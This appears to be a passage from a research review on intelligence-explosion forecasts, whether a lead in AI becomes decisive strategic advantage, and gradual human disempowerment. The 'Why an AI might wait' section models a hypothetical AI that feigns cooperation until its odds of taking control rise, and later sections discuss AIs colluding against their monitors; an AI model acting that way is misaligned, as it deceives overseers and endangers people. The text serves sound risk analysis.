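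Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit in a different way, by borrowing the reproduction number from epidemiology. If an improvement in AI leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation, its effects grow, and otherwise they die away. If the number is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effects can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More money or computing power can raise that limit only by shortening the generation or raising the number.

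Burtsev also shows that the loop can run through a whole industry. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, neither could keep an explosion going alone. But if each also passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.4 to the other's number, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Monitoring each laboratory separately could therefore miss an explosion.

### Where an explosion would stop

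Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. Then AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time to develop, and the growth rate climbs. Once development time can't shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

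Self-improving AI could run into many limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. An AI that could benefit from a whole galaxy's energy would be limited to one star's for a very long time. Silicon chips and neural networks may be much worse than the best possible computers and algorithms. Developers may lack data for skills that people rarely put into words. Improvement may also stall early because of some weakness in the system that started it.

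These ceilings could be at very different heights. Anyone who expects an explosion to end in near-perfect rationality assumes it will get past all the lower ones, but even a ceiling far below perfection could be far above humans. The choice of measure also matters, since Ord notes that unlimited effective compute might still leave an AI weak at tasks where no algorithm can score the answers, because recent training methods depend on such scores.

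### How much progress could fit into one year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the probabilities are 40% and 10%. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, and the first ChatGPT.

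The forecast starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought assumes that the developer's computing power stays constant, that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and that further efficiency gains improve AI as much as recent ones have. It ran many simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges below.

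| Quantity | Range | How Forethought chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of researchers, a list of likely gains and a simple economic model |
| r when the explosion starts | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in software efficiency and research effort, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement | A factor of a million to ten million billion | Comparison with human learning, plus a good deal of guesswork |

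The simulations also make r fall steadily to zero as the software improves toward its ceiling. This keeps A finite, but Forethought admits that r could fall in some other way.

These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more computing power for the other half. Since its simulations hold computing power constant, software must improve six times as fast to fit three years of progress into one. If the range in the table is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Forethought assumes, the chance of an initial speed-up above sixfold is about 60%. Fitting ten years into one requires a twentyfold speed-up, and the chance of that is about 17%. The headline figures are therefore close to what one would get if progress jumped to a new speed and stayed there, with no feedback. In the full simulations, runs that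 accelerate further seem to be roughly offset by runs that slow down.

Whether to trust the forecast therefore depends largely on how much 900 times as much labour would help. Forethought's median estimate is an eightfold speed-up, a little less than the cube root of 900, so it already discounts the extra labour very heavily. One of its sources is a survey of only five researchers, who expected AI progress as a whole to become 2 to 20 times faster but gave higher answers when asked to estimate each source of speed-up separately. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It is more confident that progress won't become 30 times faster without a major new approach to AI.

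### Would computing power hold it back?

An explosion lasts only if r stays above 1 through repeated doublings, even as developers use up the easiest improvements. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the point that such sustained growth "is a strong assumption". They add that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's growth would be infinite, but it leaves open when that growth would slow. If it slows only after AI has become a thousand times more efficient, humans may already be far behind.

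A shortage of computing power could slow AI's self-improvement much sooner. Developers find out which ideas work mostly by testing them. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models and about 90% for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a developer suddenly had 900 times as much research labour on the same computers, each virtual researcher would have very little computing power for experiments.

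Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments every month. It expects better algorithms to shorten training runs too. More experiments help a lot if results from small models predict what will happen in large ones, but not if researchers have to test each idea at nearly full size, because the full size keeps growing. In interviews for another forecast, AI researchers guessed that they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which suggests that they could adapt quite well. But economists who tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments got inconclusive results.

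Training may be a tighter limit than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In their extreme example, capability equals the computing power used in training, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more computers. In this case, a software explosion would soon stall. Another explanation of the evidence leaves more room for fast progress. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were looking for them, and with computing power fixed, they might have found others.

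AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training a model requires two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one step needs to almost nothing, the total falls by about half. Further improvements to that step then make almost no difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion while they last.

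Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers another use of computing power, running the AI researchers themselves. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, so enough first-year students could do the work of the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that must all be done, some of which AI can't do yet. With his values, if AI could do half of the tasks and had unlimited computing power, research output could rise at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

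AI therefore has to learn more tasks and run more efficiently, since otherwise the same computers would be spread over more and more work. Tadepalli calculates an r for each, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. His best estimate is 3.45 for learning new tasks but 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. It happened in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

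That 49% is roughly even odds, and it isn't a forecast for the world as a whole. The calculation leaves out experiments and training, the two uses of computing power most likely to slow rapid improvement. It also leaves out growth in the number of computers, which would speed improvement up. The calculation is more useful for showing that outsiders most need to know how fast AI is getting more efficient.

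### What the latest measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human labour. They measured capability with Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By their calculation, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for that to happen. Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

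The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because both figures are uncertain. The 9% is an average over 16 points, which hides any recent change, and early models helped researchers very little. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would be about 17% a point. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, but some estimates of efficiency growth are much higher. If efficiency grew sixfold a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to roughly 10%, and with tenfold growth it would fall below 8%.

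New evidence from Anthropic supports the higher estimates. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of this figure had typically been too high, so outsiders probably underestimated how much the algorithms contributed. This also weakens the case that progress stops when training runs stop growing.

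But it doesn't show that a software explosion could happen without more computers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers have been using more of it to find those algorithms. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, r is lower and the threshold is higher still. Kaplan's figures are useful evidence about efficiency, but they don't separate the effect of AI researchers from that of human researchers with more computers.

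METR measures how much AI can do by itself. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. A computer can check the answers to these tasks. The models did worse on tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

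In Epoch AI's data, too, the three measures that had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics. An explosion only requires AI to be good at whatever improves AI, so a system could get rapidly better at writing efficient code while improving slowly at diplomacy or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. But they note that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn, and then broader skills would follow quickly. Poor judgement about which tests are worth running also matters more in self-improvement than in other work, because choosing experiments is a large part of AI research.

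Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is remarkable, but the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spread their time over the rest, the whole would go only about 35% faster. It could go faster than that if AI did more of those tasks than people ever had, or slower if people had to spend much of their time checking the results.

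METR tried to measure how fast AI capabilities were advancing at Anthropic, using the internal evidence that Anthropic later mostly redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A year earlier, METR had asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The typical expert said 20%, and the typical superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record at such questions, said 8%. Growth in effective compute can't be compared directly with growth in capability, but those forecasts now look cautious.

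Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra judges that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, though Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

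The argument depends mostly on that "if". In the standard model, adding a large number of AI researchers speeds up progress whether r is above or below 1, but if r is below 1, progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Burtsev makes the same point about his reproduction number, and adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with r above or below 1. If the pace doubled again over the next few generations of models while computing power and staff stayed about the same, that would be much harder to explain without a self-amplifying loop.

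## When would greater capability turn into control of the world?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a project with a large enough lead in AI could turn that lead into control of the world. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide, goes through his chapter on the subject. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. One project gets clearly ahead of all the others.
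2. Its lead lasts, or grows, while AI is improving fastest.
3. The lead brings enough money, weapons or influence to overcome everyone else, even if they unite.
4. The people who run the project, or the AI itself, decide to use that power.
5. The winner can then stop anyone from catching up.

The first three premises imply a decisive strategic advantage, and all five imply a singleton. In support, Bostrom notes that the leading project has often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the leader could complete that transition before the runner-up had properly begun it. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use its advantage. On the last premise, he wrote in 2005 that the leader could use its superior technology to block rivals, especially in fields that mattered for its own security.

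Paul Christiano disagrees in the same reading-group guide. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for its size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and a company that spent $100 billion would have to become 100 times as productive. He accepts that a very fast jump in capability could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world.

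But a group might be able to take control without outproducing the world. If a company can win over the people who run a government, it doesn't have to defeat that government in battle.

A different objection is that very capable AI might not belong to any one side. KatjaGrace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be worth more than all human workers and still hold no strategic advantage, because they would be working for different owners, as usually happens with a new technology. The AI would have such an advantage only if its copies acted together.

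### How a fixed lead grows

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both improve at the same rate. The leader's advantage depends on how many times capability doubles in six months.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

The lead is the same length in every row. An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time, which could make a lead that hardly matters today very important.

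*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses similar reasoning to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo thinks that several times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. For example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in that era, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. The leader wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, because everyone can use published ideas and it would only need more unpublished ones than any single rival.

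He later acknowledged that his argument overlooked how hard it is to keep a lead when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 60 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a month, so the lead is six months. If better AI tools let the rival discover 100 a month, it can discover those 60 in 18 days. The leader would need 600 secrets to stay six months ahead. It could have that many if its own secret research had sped up just as much, but not if most of the new progress came from published work.

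Rivals can also steal the leader's technology. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the model itself and needs only enough computers to run it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers can't prevent such thefts, a capable rival may always be able to catch up. It also expresses doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. If the leader has to get several steps ahead, its rivals have more chances to copy its models.

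### When a small edge decides the contest

Researchers who study conflict often use a simple formula for the chance that one side wins. If the two sides have strengths x and y, then:

chance that the first side wins = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how much strength matters. When m is 1, a side that is twice as strong wins two times out of three, as in the model behind Elo ratings. When m is large, a side with even a small advantage almost always wins.

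| First side's strength compared with the second's | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 times | 44% | 10% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 times | 56% | 90% |
| 2 times | 67% | 99.9% |

Suppose AI's strength relative to humanity's doubles every year. AI's chance of winning would then take more than six years to rise from 10% to 90% if m is 1, but less than eight months if m is 10, even though AI improves at the same steady rate in both cases.

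This is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured m for a conflict between AI and humans, and no single number captures the strength of either. m might be high if the conflict consists of many small contests, because small advantages add up. A player who wins 60% of single games will win a match of 101 games about 98% of the time. But the formula always produces a winner, so it fits badly where the losing side could still do terrible damage.

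### Why an AI might wait

A takeover could also look sudden because the AI chose when to act. Suppose an AI wants more control than humans would give it and expects them to shut it down if it tries to take control and fails. It has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year, but there is a 20% chance that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 72% chance overall (80% of 90%), so it waits. A year later, waiting another year at the same risk of replacement would lower its chance from 90% to at most 80%, so it acts. Until then it has good reason to behave well, and people would see only cooperation.

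This result depends on how soon the AI expects its developer to replace it. If the chance of replacement within the year were 95%, waiting would leave the AI with a 4.5% chance of success. It would do better to try at once, with a 10% chance. Developers now release new models every few months, so failed attempts could well come before a successful one and serve as a warning. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goals could leave the attempt to the successor.

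Competition also affects the timing. Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that anyone willing to use a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to act on the first one that would work, because a rival might catch up. Pimpale also separates capabilities that work as open threats, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while secret. Usually only states can hold the open kind. A company, or an AI inside one, would probably have to rely on secrecy, so everyone else would have less warning.

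### Small forces that conquered empires

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the only country with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Francisco Pizarro's men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, whose army of about 40,000 was stationed nearby.

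Besides better weapons, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the conquerors' boldness, their horses and the divisions within both empires, which brought the Spanish many local allies, as reasons for the conquest. Smallpox also killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital in 1521, the year Cortés took it, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. The Spanish had not planned the epidemic, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could achieve by planning.

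A Portuguese example avoids some of these complications. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how the commander Afonso set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and Portugal had no obvious technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East. He had carried out the plan by 1513.

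Readers of KatjaGrace disputed whether the Spanish conquests count as precedents, since far more than a few hundred people fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. His reply weakens the idea that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés needed the Aztecs' enemies to prefer him to the Aztecs, and after the victory he asserted Spanish authority over those allies too.

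These are famous successes, however. To estimate how often small forces win, one would also have to count the expeditions that failed.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world, though some people wanted it to act while it could. Pimpale reports that senior military officers called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, also proposed preventive strikes.

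Such a war might not have succeeded. The United States had only a few bombs at first. One reader of KatjaGrace pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Even after the American arsenal had grown, President Eisenhower rejected such a war because of the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

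The bomb was also a poor means of compelling other countries. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that deterring an attack is fundamentally different from compelling another country to act, and that people who value nuclear superiority confuse the two. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States could not make it agree.

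This is good evidence that a single powerful weapon doesn't bring control of the world, even to a country with a huge economy and army. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might improve weapons, industry, persuasion and administration all at once. A misaligned AI also might not be horrified by the harm, as Eisenhower was.

### Counting the precedents

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff estimates what share of humanity's current resources AI would come to control. The study draws on classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, rather than on a single analogy. The estimates run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26% depending on the method. The averages over fifty years for each class are below.

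| What AI might resemble | What the study measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new and much cleverer species | Share of resources it takes | 6% |
| A major invention | Chance that it transforms society | 14% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 20% |
| Existing AI and automation | Projected share of the economy | 31% |

In the study, "takeover" means AI controlling resources that humans could otherwise have used, which might even leave humans better off. These numbers are therefore not the chance of an AI seizing effectively all power. An AI that controlled a fifth of the economy would not have done that. The table also mixes shares with probabilities.

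The figure for a new species is especially uncertain. Humans have taken a large share of the Earth's resources, but other apes have not, so some of the study's estimates spread the human figure over all great apes or all primates. The usual average of these estimates is 6%, but an average that gives more weight to very small values is 0.014%. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether one expects superintelligence to be like humans or like another ape. Freitas-Groff calls the study rough and offers its results as a starting point, but it does at least show that ordinary precedents make a large shift of resources to AI quite plausible.

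### What could hold a leader back?

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest obstacle to one state using AI to dominate the others. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that AI can't bring total dominance while rivals can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes, they say, because a country with 1,000 warheads would still have 50 left.

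A big enough lead in AI might weaken this obstacle. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has lasted because defence costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. AI that automated most engineering might cut the leader's cost of stopping a missile to $100,000, while a rival still paid $1 million to build each one. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that past progress was slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that they would not have time to do so during an intelligence explosion. Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that very fast progress could create periods of vulnerability, but they think people underestimate the practical constraints.

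Deterrence may also work less well against an AI than against a state. Countries need to know whom to threaten, and they might not if the AI worked through a government that seemed to be in charge. Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose, and an AI that depended on power stations and chip factories would have plenty to lose in a nuclear war.

Dependence on industry is a separate obstacle. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. If better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, one country or even one company could end up with the power. If the explosion also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence over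 it. If it needed many more factories, power would be spread across much of the world's industry.

An AI that had improved only its software would still need people to supply its electricity and repair its machines. This dependence is a reason to expect some delay, but it gives people less control than it seems to, because they could do this work without giving informed consent to what it supports. Most people who maintain a power grid, for example, don't know everything the electricity is used for.

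Rival states might also sabotage a project before it could take control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this response to any project that seems close to giving one state a monopoly on power. Rivals would have a motive to stop it either way, because a project that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it could delay superintelligence.

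Sabotage could work only if rivals noticed the danger in time. If capability doubled every month, they might have very little time between the first clear sign and a decisive lead. Sabotage is also aimed at projects, so it might do little against an AI already running in data centres around the world, including the rivals' own.

The standoff could also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that racing in the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming advantage is itself a serious danger. That danger exists even if the advantage isn't real. In one situation that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models, both states think a race will probably end in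 ruin, but they race anyway because each fears a rival's victory more.

### Would several AIs keep one another in check?

If no project gets a decisive lead, several very capable AIs might exist at once, and each could resist another's attempt to take over. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed something like this in a 2007 talk that a reader of KatjaGrace transcribed. He said humans would be too slow to monitor such systems, but "AIs could monitor AIs". In his proposal, AIs and humans would live under a constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it.

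How well this works depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose three AIs watch for violations and each misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same violation only one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three miss the same one in ten. They might also prefer to cooperate with each other. Bostrom notes that if all sufficiently advanced agents came to share the same values, they would together count as a singleton, even without any conquest.

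A balance of power among AIs could still leave humans unprotected. Kokotajlo observes that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Their rivalry kept any one of them from taking everything, but they still divided most of Africa and much of Asia among themselves. AIs could similarly prevent any one AI from taking everything while dividing up what humans now control.

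Having several AIs has one advantage over a single bad ruler. Bostrom points out that when one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. Nobody could do this under a bad worldwide singleton. But many independent powers can also fall into arms races that a singleton would prevent, and competition among AIs might slowly push humans aside without any takeover.

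Humans would be safest if the AIs enforced the same rules for them as for each other. Weak people can keep their property today partly because strong people rely on the same courts and don't want to undermine them. The colonial powers mostly denied this protection to the people they conquered. A balance of power among AIs would therefore protect humans only if some of the powerful AIs wanted to defend humans, or if harming humans would break rules that the AIs needed for their own safety.

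## Could humans lose control gradually, or keep it?

Humans could lose control without any AI or country winning a contest for it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves steadily, no AI system seeks power, and each system does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't run without people's work and cooperation. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way. Replacing people with machines would weaken both, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

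### Why institutions need people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and most customers earned their money by working too. If AI did the work, the money now paid to workers would go mainly to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make what everyone else wants. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, workers moved to other tasks, but AI might be able to do those as well. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

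Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Their need for educated workers and willing soldiers has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build beforehand may survive after the incentive to build them is gone.

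Ideas and customs have also needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI could remove this limit by writing, selecting and passing on ideas itself. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, news outlets reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people still did most of the spreading.

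A healthy institution might not be able to correct a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Suppose a government spends 60% of its revenue on its people. If they pay 80% of its taxes, abandoning them would cost it more than it saved. If they pay only 10% and AI companies pay the rest, it would save 60% of its revenue by abandoning them and lose only 10%. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

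In the milder outcome, people are rich but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

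All of this could happen without anyone deciding that humans should give up control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that institutions would come to see human judgement as an expensive delay and cut it. A company that kept people checking every decision could lose business to one that didn't.

### Many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual process, in which AI causes a series of limited harms that weaken society until it collapses after a further shock. In the paper's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they make it so fragile that a modest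 shock could start an unstoppable chain of failures.

Society can partly recover between shocks, and whether the damage builds up depends largely on how quickly it does. If a serious shock comes every five years, the damage doesn't build up when recovery takes two years, but it does when recovery takes seven, because each shock hits a society still weakened by the last one.

Humans would lose control of events in this process, but neither AI nor any other decision-maker would necessarily take their place. A collapse that destroyed power grids and chip factories would stop most AI systems too.

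### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. The accounts include many kinds of feedback that make matters worse and none that slows the process. People have often organised against disruptive technologies. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers later smashed threshing machines. Resistance to AI already includes strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

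Jedlička adds that countries will respond differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party can restrict technology that threatens its rule, so a gradual loss of human control is unlikely to proceed uniformly worldwide. He also coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. That reaction could come before the technology does, and warnings about AI might then prevent the outcomes they describe.

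The critique is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the default future, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Countries that restrict AI might fall behind rivals that don't, and then face pressure to loosen their restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance more than the critique suggests. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and argue that growing corporate influence and automated security forces would make this harder. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that people could lose control permanently, and that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

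Neither side gives a probability, but the two arguments together suggest that resistance is most likely to succeed early, because a strike by programmers puts pressure on an employer only while the employer still needs them.

### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, and they permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI or handing over decisions for a while isn't enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every action or understanding every system, but they must be able to challenge important decisions, change the goals and revise the rules.

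The two conditions can come apart.

| | People could realistically take back control | People could not |
|---|---|---|
| **People still have influence** | Ordinary delegation | Influence that lasts only while those with power allow it |
| **People have lost influence** | Temporary loss | Permanent disempowerment |

The top right case would be easy to miss. Elections would still take place and AI systems would still follow instructions, so the arrangement could look much like ordinary delegation. People would notice the difference only if they tried to change something important and failed.

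It is also much harder to show that humans have lost control permanently than to show that they have lost it, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Most of the evidence about jobs, taxes and culture concerns the loss itself. The strongest argument for permanence is that automated surveillance and weapons could remove revolution as a last resort, but no country has yet automated its security forces enough to test this.

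### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and say that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI changes society only after several slow steps. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. If these steps took two, two, three and ten years, the process would take 17 years, and even if AI made the research instant, it would still take 15. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle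 of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people don't always use the AI they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

They also think people can control AI by placing external limits on what it can do, without first giving it the right goals. An AI can't remove a legal requirement or gain a permission it lacks by improving its own design. In the future they describe, more and more human work consists of controlling AI. They call this a prescription as well as a prediction, so it depends partly on people choosing to keep those limits.

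*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough. But AI could spread slowly and still disempower people gradually. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a broad family of views in which AI replaces much human work but people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues would count some versions of that world as the milder form of disempowerment. They doubt that people could keep their position for long once nobody needed their work.

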